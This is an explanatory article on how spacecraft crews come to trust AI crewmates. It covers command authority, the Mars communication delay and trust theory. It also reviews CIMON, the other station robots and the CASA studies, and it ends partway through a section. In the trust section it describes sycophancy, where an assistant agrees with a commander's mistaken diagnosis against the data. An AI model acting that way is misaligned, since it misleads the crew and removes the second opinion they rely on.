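# How spacecraft crews regard and trust AI crew members

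## Crews, command and the meaning of trust

An AI crewmate is an artificial intelligence system that shares a spacecraft crew's tasks and communicates with its members. The term describes a job and does not imply that the system is a person. Astronauts have tried early versions, including CIMON, a free-floating talking robot that has flown on the International Space Station. Engineers planning longer voyages want systems that can do more, such as diagnose a failed pump or advise on an injury when nobody on Earth can answer in time. Whether a crew would act on that advice depends partly on the machine and partly on the crew, which lives under a commander and far from help.

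### Who commands a spacecraft

A crew has one leader aboard and another on the ground. For the International Space Station (ISS), the partner agencies set out the division of authority in a code of conduct. Its legal text is published in *Space Flight*, the part of the US Code of Federal Regulations that covers NASA crews. The commander is the highest authority among the people in orbit, and directs the crew, maintains order, looks after everyone's safety and may use "any reasonable and necessary means" to do so. The flight director, in mission control, directs the mission as a whole, and the commander works under the flight director's direction.

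This leaves most day-to-day authority with the ground team. The commander can independently change the crew's routine to deal with contingencies, urgent safety work or critical flight operations, but otherwise follows the flight director's plan. Altering station property also requires the flight director's permission, unless immediate safety is at stake. Many decisions are never discussed in orbit because planners make them before launch and write them into the Flight Rules.

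Crew members must obey the commander, and those provided by NASA risk a fine or up to a year in prison if they wilfully refuse. But the commander must also keep relations in the crew "harmonious and cohesive" through a participative style of leadership.

The code dates from 2000 and has no category for software that gives advice. It defines a crewmember as "any person approved for flight" and lists crewmembers and equipment separately under the commander's authority. On a plain reading, a talking assistant is equipment, with no place in the order of succession and no standing to contest an order. The code does not prevent a crew from treating it as a colleague.

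The Code of Federal Regulations is blunter about NASA missions that do not involve the station, giving the commander "absolute authority" to keep order and protect the people and the craft. The commander may use physical force and may restrain anyone aboard until the crew can hand that person over on Earth. In normal conditions, the commander still answers to the flight director. Only the NASA Administrator, or someone the Administrator designates, can decide that a commander is no longer able to command. A NASA expedition to Mars would fall under these rules as they stand, and the last one works only if the crew can communicate with Earth.

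### What distance and confinement change

Mars can be so far from Earth that a question and its answer, sent by radio at the speed of light, take about 40 minutes. NASA sources put the maximum one-way delay at 20 minutes (Vera, 2025, in *From Space to Street*, a talk from the agency's Ames Research Center), 22 minutes (NASA, 2023) and 24 minutes (*The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations*). Vera also expects periodic communication blackouts of up to two weeks.

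The delay matters because present-day crews do little of their own troubleshooting. At any moment of a mission, more than 80 specialists on the ground are watching data, spotting faults and planning responses, according to *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* (Parisi, Panontin and colleagues, 2023). A Mars crew would have four to six people. To find out which jobs would have to be done aboard, Parisi and colleagues worked through real emergencies from Apollo and ISS records on paper, adding a communication delay.

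With almost no communication delay, controllers can send most commands themselves and stop a mistake as it happens. At about three seconds, the lag of the Apollo flights, the crew handles hands-on tasks such as piloting. At five to ten seconds, controllers start to lose the ability to oversee delicate work, and at one to five minutes the crew probably has to make some urgent decisions alone. At around ten minutes, the crew handles the entire immediate response. The researchers call everything past three seconds notional because no crew has yet flown with a longer lag.

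One of their cases shows what this would mean in practice. In 2013 the pump in one of the station's cooling loops shut down automatically, and critical systems risked overheating. A controller on the ground began restarting the loop at once, while the crew continued its normal work. Half an hour later the loop was still too cold, so controllers began testing a valve, and engineers retrieved manufacturing data that existed only on the ground. The repair took 12 days of round-the-clock work and ended in a spacewalk to replace the pump module.

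If the same fault occurred on a ship bound for Mars, with four people aboard and a 20-minute communication delay with Earth, the crew would have about 30 alarms to sort through. Two of them would try to restart the pump, one doing the work and one checking it, while the other two decided which systems to shut down. When the restart failed, the crew would have to test the valve themselves, because controllers would not risk sending commands to a ship whose condition they could not see. Someone would also have to keep Earth informed. Parisi and colleagues judge that this work would overwhelm a small crew, and conclude that the ship would need more expertise and data on board.

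The staffing shortage that Parisi and colleagues establish is the main argument for an AI crewmate, though an AI system is only one possible way to fill it. Medicine has a similar gap. Wojdecka and Platt's *Transdisciplinary Design of Trust-Driven Clinical Decision Support Interface for Cyber-Physical Human Teams* draws on interviews with 25 spaceflight specialists and design workshops about an imagined two-year Mars mission. Participants described a "digital crew member" that would advise the crew's medics in technical language and help everyone else in an emergency. Because this is a design concept, it is evidence of what specialists want but little evidence of how astronauts would react to it.

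In the slides for *From Space to Street*, mission control still handles everything that is not urgent. The crew would therefore need an onboard adviser most in the first 40 minutes of an emergency, when nobody on Earth can check its advice.

Distance also confines the crew. People can leave the ISS fairly quickly, and supply ships visit it. On the way to Mars there would be little or no resupply and hardly any chance of evacuation. Nobody could resign, and no replacement could arrive. A commander who restrained a crew member would have to keep that person aboard, fed and guarded by people who already have other jobs. In the cooling-loop example, all four astronauts have a post, so an injury or a feud removes a safety check that the other three depend on. Having an AI that the crew no longer believes would be a similar loss, because nobody could deliver a better one.

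### Trust, reliance and calibration

The most influential account of trust in machines is *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that draws on laboratory work and on studies of ships, factories and aircraft. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Trust differs from reliance, which is what the person does, such as following a machine's advice or leaving the machine switched on.

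People tend to rely on machines they trust, but trust and reliance can each occur without the other. Lee and See point out that operators may trust a system and still not use it, because they have no time to engage it or because doing so takes more effort than it saves.

The opposite case, cooperation without trust, matters more on a spacecraft. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a theoretical paper about people at work, argues that someone may cooperate with a person they distrust because they have no alternative. A crew on its way to Mars has few alternatives. An astronaut who follows a machine's diagnosis may believe it or may have nothing better to try, and an observer who sees only her actions cannot tell which.

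Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the system performs the task at hand. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Their example of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. Their example of distrust is paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. A designer who simply tries to make a crew trust a machine more may therefore make things worse.

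Crews can also calibrate their trust to particular functions and moments, rather than holding one level of trust in the whole system. Lee and See call the degree to which they do this "specificity". A crew with highly specific trust might accept an assistant's reading of a checklist but doubt its theory about a stuck valve. It might also trust the same system less once the ship is in a condition the designers didn't foresee. These distinctions are hard to learn if the assistant sounds equally confident about everything.

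### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Trust between people depends on more than performance. Mayer and colleagues chose three grounds for it from a long list in earlier research: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a brilliant analyst may be the wrong person to call an important customer. Benevolence is the truster's belief that the other party wants to do them good, apart from any selfish motive. Integrity is the truster's belief that the other party sticks to principles the truster finds acceptable. A serious lack of any of the three can undermine trust, but Mayer and colleagues treat each as a matter of degree and leave open how low any of them can fall before trust fails.

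Predictability is not on their list. They give the example of a boss who always punishes anyone who brings bad news. Subordinates can predict the punishment, so they stay silent.

To apply this scheme to machines, Lee and See replaced the three grounds with performance (what the system does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024) explain the change in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*. Ability translates easily, but benevolence arguably requires intentions, which machines lack, so a judgement about a machine's goodwill becomes a judgement about its designers.

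An AI system's competence mainly affects whether a crew trusts its ability, and this kind of trust can be brittle. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) cites a pilot's remark about a system that takes over a fighter jet to stop it hitting the ground. The pilot thought a single mistake would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The paper also notes that this kind of system, which entered the F-16 fleet in 2014, has saved 13 pilots. Distrusting a good system can therefore endanger pilots, as can trusting a bad one.

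Deference, which means yielding to another's order or judgement, bears mostly on integrity. Obeying an order is different from agreeing with an opinion. An assistant that stops a pump on the commander's order respects the chain of command, a principle the whole crew presumably accepts. But if the commander blames a sensor when the data point to the valve, and the assistant agrees, researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to tell users what they want to hear. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, it damages integrity because the assistant's statements no longer follow from its evidence. It also damages ability because the crew loses the second opinion the assistant was there to provide. The commander, who has the most authority aboard, might well enjoy the agreement and trust the assistant more, which would be poor calibration.

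Between people, trust based on benevolence usually involves feeling, as McGrath and colleagues note, and beliefs about attachment and loyalty. A lonely astronaut may credit a machine with goodwill because it sounds warm, although the warmth is a design choice and any relevant goodwill belongs to the agency or company behind it. Mayer and colleagues ask whether an employee would confess a mistake to a manager who was able and honest but had no particular attachment to him. An astronaut deciding whether to tell an AI medical assistant about a symptom faces a similar question, especially if she suspects that the record will affect her next assignment.

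Mayer and colleagues also propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship and that benevolence becomes more important as the parties get to know each other. If the same were true of machines, a crew's first impressions of an AI crewmate would be a poor guide to how much they trusted it after a year in a closed cabin. But the proposition is about people, and such long confinement is hard to study.

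### What analog missions can show

The usual substitute is the analog mission, a simulated space mission on Earth in which volunteers live in isolation and confinement. Researchers can impose a communication delay, stage faults and watch the same small group for weeks. *Mars Mission Communication Delays and Impact on Mission Controller Performance, Workload* (2025), for instance, describes a 21-day analog mission in which researchers imposed a 20-minute one-way delay and measured mission controllers' task performance and perceived workload and stress. Such studies are good at showing where conversation between crew and ground breaks down. They could also show whether people keep consulting an AI assistant after the novelty wears off.

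Simulation studies provide weaker evidence about emergencies. Parisi and colleagues found few that combined the longest Mars communication delays with faults as complex and urgent as those of real missions. They quote an earlier warning that low-fidelity simulations may understate the harm that delay does, particularly in dangerous or abnormal situations. Real expeditions also differ from Mars missions in important ways. Apollo crews were small but their flights were short, oil-rig workers can talk to shore in real time, and submarines and Antarctic stations tend to have large, experienced crews with spares to hand. *Determining Simulation Fidelity Necessary for Evaluating Onboard Vehicle Capabilities and Crew Roles* (Wu, Parisi and colleagues, 2024) addresses how closely a simulation must match a real ship before it can test crew roles.

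Even a faithful simulation makes trust hard to study, because trust by definition involves vulnerability. Mayer and colleagues cite an older argument that a proper study of trust needs meaningful stakes and a person who knows about the risk. Because organisers can stop an analog mission and open the door, a volunteer who follows a machine's advice about a simulated leak risks some embarrassment and perhaps the experiment. It isn't obvious whether real danger would make her rely heavily on the machine or ignore it. Volunteers may also differ from professional astronauts in training and command experience, although a 2025 survey asked both groups about AI.

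## Machines that have flown with astronauts and how they were received

NASA's first astronauts objected to an automatic system before any of them had flown. Engineers had designed the Mercury capsule to fly itself, partly because nobody knew whether a person could work in weightlessness, and a chimpanzee rode in it before a man did. The seven astronauts, all military test pilots, pressed for a proper window, a hatch they could open from inside and better manual control of where the capsule pointed, and they largely got their way.

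Two flights helped the astronauts' case for manual control. In February 1962 a faulty thruster upset the automatic controls in John Glenn's capsule, and he steered by hand for most of his second and third orbits. In May 1963 electrical faults disabled Gordon Cooper's automatic system, so he flew the re-entry manually.

The objection was only partly about reliability. A test pilot's standing depended on flying, and other pilots joked that a Mercury astronaut was "Spam in a can". People may want to control a machine even when they expect it to work perfectly, so a crew's demand for manual control does not by itself show distrust.

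On 20 July 1969, a few minutes into Apollo 11's descent to the Moon, the guidance computer displayed alarm 1202, and the crew had to decide whether to keep relying on it. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin did not know what the code meant, so Armstrong asked Houston. Jack Garman, a software specialist in a back room of mission control, had a handwritten list of the alarms, which he had made after controllers needlessly called off a landing in a rehearsal because of an alarm. Garman judged that the descent could continue as long as the alarm was not constant. Guidance officer Steve Bales agreed, and within about half a minute Houston told the crew they were "go".

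During the Apollo 11 landing, spurious radar signals overloaded the guidance computer. Its software restarted, dropped the less important jobs and kept steering. Armstrong and Aldrin couldn't see any of this from the cabin. They relied on the computer because they trusted people on the ground who understood it. A crew landing on Mars could not rely on people on Earth in this way, because the answer would arrive long after the crew had landed or crashed.

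Near the surface, Armstrong took over the steering to get past a crater full of boulders. In *Digital Apollo* (2008), the historian David Mindell points out that the commander took over the steering on all six Moon landings. Even then, the computer turned the commander's hand movements into engine commands, so "manual" control was shared.

### CIMON and its makers

CIMON, the Crew Interactive Mobile Companion, has a voice and a face, whereas the Apollo computer had a keypad and a numerical display. The robot is a five-kilogram plastic sphere the size of a medicine ball, with a screen that shows either a simple cartoon face or the instructions for a job. According to *World premiere* (2018), published by the German Aerospace Center (DLR), DLR commissioned CIMON with money from Germany's economics ministry, Airbus built it, IBM supplied the speech software, and doctors at Ludwig Maximilian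 University in Munich advised on the human aspects. The team of about 50 people started work in August 2016.

Twelve internal fans move CIMON, a spherical robot, around the cabin and let it turn towards whoever is speaking, nod or shake its "head". It is meant to do routine jobs: show a procedure while the astronaut keeps both hands free, film experiments, look for lost objects and take inventory. Marco Trovatello, a spokesman at the European Space Agency (ESA), explained in *AI Robot CIMON Debuts at International Space Station* that astronauts otherwise have to float over to a laptop to look up each procedure.

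The sponsors also intended CIMON to have a social role, and they presented it as a teammate before any crew had worked with it. In March 2018, before the launch, DLR (2018) was already announcing it as the station's new "crew member". DLR's *Project CIMON* (2020), a set of slides for a later space congress, shows an astronaut and the robot side by side above the formula "Human + Machine = Team". The slides also describe CIMON as having a "character" and a set of moods, which the designers created through wording, intonation, facial expressions and movement.

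Nearly all of CIMON's language processing happened on the ground. When an astronaut spoke, the robot sent the audio over the station's Wi-Fi to a satellite link. The audio then passed through NASA and the Columbus Control Centre near Munich to a support centre in Lucerne, Switzerland, and from there over the internet to IBM's computers in Frankfurt. One program there converted the speech to text, a second identified the speaker's request and chose an answer, and a third converted the answer to speech to send back. The satellite link alone took 0.4 seconds each way, and Trovatello put the usual response time at a couple of seconds.

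The second program matters most for what happened in orbit. In assistants of this generation, developers list the requests they expect and prepare replies, and the software picks the closest match. CIMON could not learn from its conversations, and people had to train it. A present-day language model, by contrast, composes each answer afresh.

A crew on the way to Mars could not use this design because of the communication delay, so the ship would need the whole speech system on board.

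### Ninety minutes with the commander

German ESA astronaut Alexander Gerst was commanding the station when he took CIMON out of its box on 15 November 2018. He told it to wake up, and it replied, "What can I do for you?" Ground controllers flew it remotely at first. It then turned on its own, found Gerst's face and pointed itself at him. At his request, it displayed the steps of a student experiment with crystals, played a song, and took a photo and a video of him. He put it away after 90 minutes.

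The first published assessments came from the people who had made and run the robot. Airbus' *Project CIMON* (2018), issued the next day, reports that the robot passed its tests "with flying colours". Gwendolyne Pascua, who guided Gerst through the session from Lucerne, told DLR that the voice communication "worked perfectly". Neither release mentions any trouble with the song.

ESA then released a video of the session, which IFLScience dates to 30 November. About three minutes in, Gerst asks for "The Man-Machine" by the German band Kraftwerk, which ESA says was his favourite song. CIMON plays it, but problems start when Gerst wants to move on.

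ESA's text for the video contains no transcript, so the wording here comes from press accounts, which differ slightly. In the version from GOAT, an Australian website, Gerst asks the robot to stop the music and take a video with its front camera. The robot confirms the video, then invites him to sing along to some favourite hits. Gerst tells the camera, "He's still in music mode," and says, "Cancel music." The robot answers that it loves music you can dance to. He repeats the command, and it announces more hits.

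Quartz's *There's an AI robot sulking in the international space station* includes the line about singing along without any confirmation of the video. The accounts agree on the main point, that CIMON did not carry out a simple order its commander had given more than once.

While Gerst was describing the problem to support staff on the ground, CIMON interrupted with its famous line, "Be nice, please." Gerst protested, apparently joking, that he was nice, and added, "He just doesn't know me when I'm not nice." The robot then asked, "Don't you like it here with me?" According to IFLScience, it also told him not to be so mean.

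Most of the emotion in the published story comes from its writers. Quartz describes the robot as rolling its eyes, sounding defensive and sulking. GOAT says it edged closer to Gerst as if daring him to stop the music. Even ESA joked that CIMON likes the music so much that "he does not want to stop". In fact, the voice assistant failed to leave one of its modes, and the sphere had trouble holding its position. IFLScience describes it as drifting down from Gerst's eye level, which may be the same movement that GOAT presented as menacing.

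None of these accounts explains what triggered the plea to be nice. One plausible explanation is that the microphones picked up Gerst's complaint to the ground, and the software matched it to a reply written for an unhappy user. Although the system had no feelings, it delivered lines about hurt feelings while he was trying to report a fault. A beep or a plain "command not understood" would have given him more information about what was wrong.

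In the footage, Gerst called the robot "he" and bantered with it as he might with a colleague. Within the same minute he also treated it as equipment, diagnosing it as stuck in a mode, repeating the command and reporting the malfunction. He seems to have had no difficulty doing both. It is hard to tell from this whether he trusted CIMON more or less afterwards. ESA reported that he was happy with the outing and hoped to see the robot in action again, but that is the agency's summary rather than his own assessment. Nothing depended on the song, and the same failure would have mattered more in an assistant that was meant to be shutting a valve.

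The first CIMON spent 14 months on the station. A week after the session, Trovatello said Gerst had finished working with it and described it as a technology demonstration, not yet a full AI crew member like those in films.

### From CIMON-2 to hide-and-seek

CIMON-2, the second version, reached the station in December 2019 with more sensitive microphones, more stable software and about 30 percent more battery life. The Italian astronaut Luca Parmitano tried it in February 2020. According to DLR's *CIMON-2 makes its debut on the ISS* (2020), he told it by voice to fly to the biology laboratory in the European module, and it flew there regardless of its starting position. It also took pictures on command and showed them to him. CIMON-2 could also analyse the emotional tone of a speaker's language, but only when the astronaut switched this on.

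DLR describes its project team as "delighted" with CIMON-2 but does not quote Parmitano. DLR says in the release that the project is meant to find out whether such an assistant could reduce stress from isolation or from friction in the crew, but it gives no measurements of stress.

Airbus' *CIMON On ISS* (2021) announced a more systematic test, a pilot study called "Human interaction with AI and CIMON", in which the robot itself would be the research subject. The contract provided for up to four astronaut missions, starting with the German astronaut Matthias Maurer. He was to be the first astronaut to let CIMON guide him through a complete experiment. The plan also included a quiz for schoolchildren and a tour of the station. DLR's *CIMON* lists Maurer's session among the successful demonstrations and names the Swedish astronaut Marcus Wandt as the next user.

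There are no known published results on whether these astronauts accepted or trusted CIMON, though some may exist. Axiom Space, which organised Wandt's flight, links to a publication from the pilot study on its page *CIMON*. The robot's developers have reported that most users gave positive feedback, but this is weak evidence because they were describing their own product and gave no breakdown of what users liked.

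The closest thing to a scholarly account is a chapter in *Aerospace Psychology and Human Factors*, a handbook edited by Koglbauer and Biede-Straussberger (2025). The lead author is Till Eisenberg, Airbus's project manager for CIMON, and the other contributors include DLR's project manager and one of the Munich doctors. The editors describe the chapter as being about how to give a machine humanlike features without making it unsettling, which is a design question. Even a full report from the pilot study would cover only a handful of astronauts, each using the robot in a few scheduled sessions.

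In July 2025 the agencies tested a new way to control Int-Ball2, a flying camera that Japan's space agency, JAXA, has on the station. Controllers in Tsukuba normally operate it, but in this test, called ICHIBAN (Japanese for "the first"), the astronaut Takuya Onishi controlled it through CIMON. According to IBM's *German, Japanese Space Agencies Achieve Robotics Milestone Aboard International Space Station* (2025), Onishi spoke to CIMON, whose software recognised the command and passed it over the station's networks to Int-Ball2 in another module. Int-Ball2 moved and sent its pictures back to CIMON's screen. Onishi used them to play hide-and-seek, looking for a Rubik's Cube, a hammer, some screwdrivers and a retired camera robot.

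In this test, unlike earlier sessions, an astronaut who saw the wrong picture would have to work out whether CIMON had misheard him, the network had lost data or Int-Ball2 had gone to the wrong place. His trust in CIMON would then depend on the behaviour of Int-Ball2, which he could not see. IBM reports that Onishi found the hidden items, but does not mention how many commands failed or how often engineers stepped in. Public outreach was one of the mission's three stated objectives.

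NASA's *JAXA astronaut Takuya Onishi sets up the CIMON AI-powered robotic assistant* (2025) notes that Onishi was also the station's commander, so in the two best-documented sessions CIMON took orders from the highest-ranking person on board. The agencies have described no test in which two crew members gave it conflicting instructions, or in which it had reason to contradict anyone.

### Robots without a personality

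Int-Ball2 has done most of its work without CIMON. It is a 20-centimetre sphere that has been in the Japanese module since 2023. Astronauts spend about a tenth of their working time on photography, and the robot is meant to save them some of that time by letting people on the ground move the camera. It has filmed maintenance work on a furnace and checked a fire indicator that an astronaut used to inspect once a year. Its eye-like lights show what the robot and its camera are doing, but it doesn't converse or express moods.

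NASA's three Astrobees, named Bumble, Honey and Queen, are broadly similar robots, each a cube about 30 centimetres across. Bualat, Smith and colleagues, in *Astrobee*, say the robots are meant to serve as a research platform and as a mobile camera for controllers on the ground. Outside scientists can fly their own software and hardware on them. The robots can fly themselves or take remote commands, and by 2025 they had completed more than 175 sessions in orbit. Gohd (2026), in *Robot cube explores the International Space Station*, found the programme still very active seven years after the first two arrived.

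Astrobee and Int-Ball2 recharge at docking stations and can leave them without help, whereas an astronaut has to unpack CIMON and put it away again. That alone could explain why Astrobee and Int-Ball2 fly more often, so the record doesn't show that plain robots work better or that personality was a gimmick. The main users of Astrobee and Int-Ball2 are also on the ground. Int-Ball2 doesn't tell astronauts anything they would have to believe, so they only need to tolerate its presence.

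Tolerating a camera robot still takes some trust, though mostly in people. Strangers can steer the camera around the place where astronauts live and work, so the crew may wonder who is watching. Int-Ball2's lights show when it is collecting data, Astrobee's visual cues warn the crew that video may be going to Earth, and CIMON has a mechanical button that takes it offline. Ground teams also tell the crew before each robot's activities begin. Astronauts rely on the controllers to use the camera as they said they would, much as the Apollo 11 crew relied on Garman.

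Writers have nonetheless described the space station's robots as colleagues and companions. NASA headlined a photograph of an Astrobee and CIMON together *Robot Colleagues Meet Aboard the International Space Station*. Gohd compares Astrobee to the alien friend in *Project Hail Mary* and thinks it "really looks like a companion". Astrobee is a toaster-sized cube that does not converse. Since a writer on Earth can still see it as a companion, the word is weak evidence of how the crew regard it.

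### Assistants on the Russian and Chinese stations

In July 2026 Sergei Krikalev, a former cosmonaut who oversees crewed programmes at the Russian space agency Roscosmos, described an experiment in which AI helps the crew on the Russian side of the ISS compile their daily reports. *ИИ уже работает на МКС* ("AI is already working on the ISS"), a short item in the Russian technology press, reports his account but does not name the system or quote any cosmonaut who has used it.

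This modest drafting task may be a better way to start building trust than talking with a spherical robot. The cosmonaut knows what happened that day, so he can spot a mistake in the draft before sending it and learn over some weeks which parts the system gets right. That experience would not help him judge its advice about a failed pump, where the crew may be unable to find out the right answer in time.

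China's Tiangong station has had at least two assistants. One is Xiaohang, a small flying robot that the Shenzhou-19 crew tested. *Smart robot helps out astronauts on China's Tiangong space station (video)* describes it turning itself and taking photos on command, and says later versions are planned to inspect the cabin and manage supplies. In January 2026 the Shenzhou-21 crew were still testing how it flew and responded to touch, and collecting data to improve its movement. CGTN (2026), a state broadcaster, called Xiaohang the crew's "old friend" when they had been in orbit for less than 80 days.

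The other is Wukong AI, a large AI model named after the Monkey King in the novel *Journey to the West*. China Daily's *Space station crew gains AI assistant* (2025) reports that it arrived on a cargo ship in July 2025 and that Shenzhou-20's three astronauts had it available for their third spacewalk. They asked it about the schedule and gave positive feedback. A second China Daily article (2025) describes its screen, where a cartoon Monkey King in a spacesuit floats above the Earth and introduces himself. The system is meant to help with complex operations, faults and the crew's psychological state.

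Of the machines here, Wukong comes closest on paper to the adviser a Mars crew would need, since its remit includes handling faults. The reports describe the crew using it for much less. They could have looked up a schedule themselves or asked the ground about it. All the evidence on Wukong's reception comes from state media, which would be unlikely to publish a crew member's complaint, and there is no sign of an independent evaluation.

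### How much a demonstration can prove

Trust requires uncertainty and vulnerability. An astronaut in orbit faces plenty of both, but the demonstrations were designed so that neither came from relying on the robot. Gerst and Onishi risked nothing important on the machine being right. A support team talked Gerst through his session with CIMON, which at worst could have wasted an hour and a half of his time, and Onishi's task was to look for a toy.

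Planners scheduled the sessions with CIMON, and the astronauts carried them out as part of their job. Their cooperation is poor evidence of trust, since a conscientious astronaut will follow the procedure even for a robot she considers useless. Taking CIMON out of its box unasked would be better evidence, but the published accounts don't describe any crew doing so.

The accounts of CIMON come mainly from the organisations that funded, built or flew it. Astronauts publicly represent the space agencies involved and know they are being filmed, so a smile in these videos is weak evidence of trust. A visible problem is more informative, because nobody had a reason to stage it. We can therefore learn more about working with CIMON from the few minutes of unwanted music than from the rest of the session.

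General statements by astronauts have a similar limit. In 2026, Christina Koch, who flew on NASA's Artemis II mission, discussed AI and robotics with James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google. According to Infobae's Spanish-language report, she said that astronauts see robots as partners, not as the rivals people often imagine. She said she would welcome technology that can extend what the human mind can do on the spot, and that she wants to combine a crew's adaptability and judgement with the processing power of machines.

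Koch is an experienced astronaut, and there is no reason to doubt that she meant what she said. Her remarks are evidence that she, at least, is willing to work with AI. But they are conditional and concern AI in general, and her host works for a company that sells it. The Mercury astronauts might have agreed with everything she said and still asked for manual control of their spacecraft.

NASA's tests of AI decision aids on the ISS come closer to showing what crews do when they can choose whether to use AI. Most of the aids were ordinary programs on laptops and mobile devices. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an overview of that work, reports that human-factors engineers helped to design the screens and evaluated data from the trials in orbit. One program looked for anomalies in TOCA, an instrument that tests the station's drinking water. The crew "generally disregarded" it, and NASA did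 not use it in later demonstrations.

The overview attributes this to the program's output, which did not call for any direct action by the crew, rather than to distrust. The crew may have believed every alert but had no use for it.

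## How a crew comes to see a machine as a teammate or as equipment

A crew may treat a clever machine as equipment and a simple one as a companion. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, give the example of Paro, a robotic baby seal that people respond to socially although it has no autonomy. An automated warehouse cart may plan its own work and steer around people without anyone feeling any relationship with it.

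People seem to come to see a machine as a colleague in steps. A name, a voice or a face prompts them to behave socially towards it. They begin to explain its actions by its intentions, and then to expect loyalty or initiative from it. Maintenance has the opposite effect, because people can open a machine up, reset it or replace it. No published study appears to have followed a spacecraft crew through this process, so the evidence comes from laboratory participants, office workers and soldiers.

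### Politeness to a computer

In the early 1990s Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University, and his colleagues argued that people apply social rules to computers even when they know they are dealing with a machine. Nass and Byron Reeves made this idea, known as Computers Are Social Actors (CASA), famous in their book *The Media Equation* (1996). They argued that human brains evolved when only living things behaved socially, so people respond to a computer's social signals without first having to believe that it has feelings.

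One of the experiments, published in 1994 and described in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023), tested whether people are polite to computers. A desktop computer showed each student 20 facts about American culture and then gave them a 12-question test. It told every student that they had got the same eight answers right, and praised its own teaching. The students then scored the computer from 1 to 9 on qualities such as competence and warmth. Some entered their scores on that computer, and others on an identical one in the next room.

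People usually speak more kindly of someone when that person is the one asking. The students did the same with the computer that had taught them. Those who rated it on that same machine gave it an average of 5.6, while those who rated it on a machine next door gave it 4.5. The result is more striking because the program had no voice or face and called itself "this computer" instead of "I". However, each group had only ten students.

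When Heyselaar repeated the experiment in 2022 with 132 participants at a Dutch university, the average was 5.7 on both computers. She suggests that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. Another possibility she raises is that people now assume all computers are connected, so they were polite in both rooms. Both averages are close to the "polite" score from 1994, which is consistent with this second explanation, but Dutch students in 2022 may use rating scales differently from the Stanford students in the original experiment.

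A shipboard assistant that runs on every screen would leave the crew no separate screen on which to evaluate it. A space agency that collects the crew's opinions of the assistant through the assistant itself may get flattering answers.

Age may matter too. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, a preprint, reports that adults aged 18 to 29 no longer respond to computers socially, whereas those aged 43 to 51 still do, and attributes this to familiarity. Many astronauts fly in their forties. But if the cause is growing up with computers, people now in their twenties will stay indifferent as they age, and some of them will be the right age for a Mars crew.

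People don't seem to treat robots fully like humans either. *One size fits all?* adapted a test of everyday considerateness, in which a person choosing an item can leave the next person a real choice or take it away. Participants were less considerate to robots than to people, even after the researchers adjusted the task to suit robots. By contrast, *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that CASA should still apply to large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, because they are new and send much richer social signals than a 1990s desktop. That expectation is reasonable, but it will weaken as the models become ordinary.

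On a long mission, the novelty of an AI crew member would have time to fade. Heyselaar cites a study in which people talked to a chatbot over three weeks and found it less likeable and less believable with each conversation. In contrast, *Will human-autonomy teaming (HAT) mean that AI will be viewed more as a teammate than a tool* reports that participants who saw more simulated conversations between an AI and a user rated the AI as more like a human teammate. The two results may be compatible, because people who read a few conversations learn what the system can do, and people who talk to it for three weeks also learn its limits.

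Depending on a machine may do more to make a crew see it as a teammate than the machine's social signals do. In another of Nass's experiments, reported in *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996), participants who learned that their result would depend on the computer's work as well as their own felt part of a team with it and were more open to its suggestions. Those who only shared a team name and colour with it did not. Two summaries of the experiment differ from the paper. *Talking body* says that people viewed a computer more positively when it was labelled a "teammate", and *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions* credits a shared team colour. A crew that needs an assistant to diagnose faults depends on it, whether or not it is called a teammate.

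### Intentions and expectations

Lyons and colleagues argue that people can work with a fully predictable machine without any social context. When they cannot see why a machine acts, they may need to make assumptions about its goals and abilities. In one experiment they cite, people followed a program's advice to re-route a drone twice as often when it showed them the reasons. Showing the reasons also removed an earlier link between how much people trusted the program and how often they complied. They could judge the advice itself, so their opinion of the program mattered less. Likewise, an astronaut who can see the pressure readings behind a diagnosis has less need to guess at the assistant's goals.

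Crew members' reactions to an AI may also depend on whether they think it can feel or act autonomously. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, gave 2,702 people descriptions of an AI that was autonomous, able to feel, both or neither. Describing it as able to feel did more to make people credit it with a mind and moral importance, while describing it as autonomous did more to make it seem threatening. A designer who gives a ship's assistant more autonomy but keeps its manner mechanical may therefore make it more useful but less welcome. However, the participants were reacting to written descriptions, whereas a crew would have months of experience with the assistant's real behaviour.

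Once people see intentions in a machine, they hold it to a different standard. Lyons and colleagues compare an autopilot with a wingman, the pilot who flies alongside another to protect him. A pilot readily trusts an autopilot with his life, but would probably recoil if a drone replaced his wingman on a dangerous mission. He can easily verify what the autopilot is doing, but he would have to believe that the drone would help him when he needed it.

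Blaha and Morris, in *Can Machine Learning be a Good Teammate?*, report a survey of more than 1,100 users of commercial smart devices. Respondents thought a good teammate is reliable and communicative, builds a human-like relationship with the user, and takes on work when someone is overloaded. They were thinking of consumer products, but a four-person crew with a failed pump would want much the same help with its workload.

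Loyalty and initiative can conflict. Suppose the assistant notices that the flight engineer has skipped two inspections. Telling the commander would show initiative, but the engineer might well feel betrayed. Nobody would accuse a pressure gauge of betrayal for displaying the same information.

### Six facets, applied to a failed pump

*An integrative model of autonomous agent teammate-likeness* (Wynne and Lyons, 2018) describes what people perceive when they see a machine as a teammate. The model's six facets all concern the person's perception, not what the machine really is. The cooling-loop failure from the first section, now set on a ship bound for Mars, illustrates what each facet might mean aboard.

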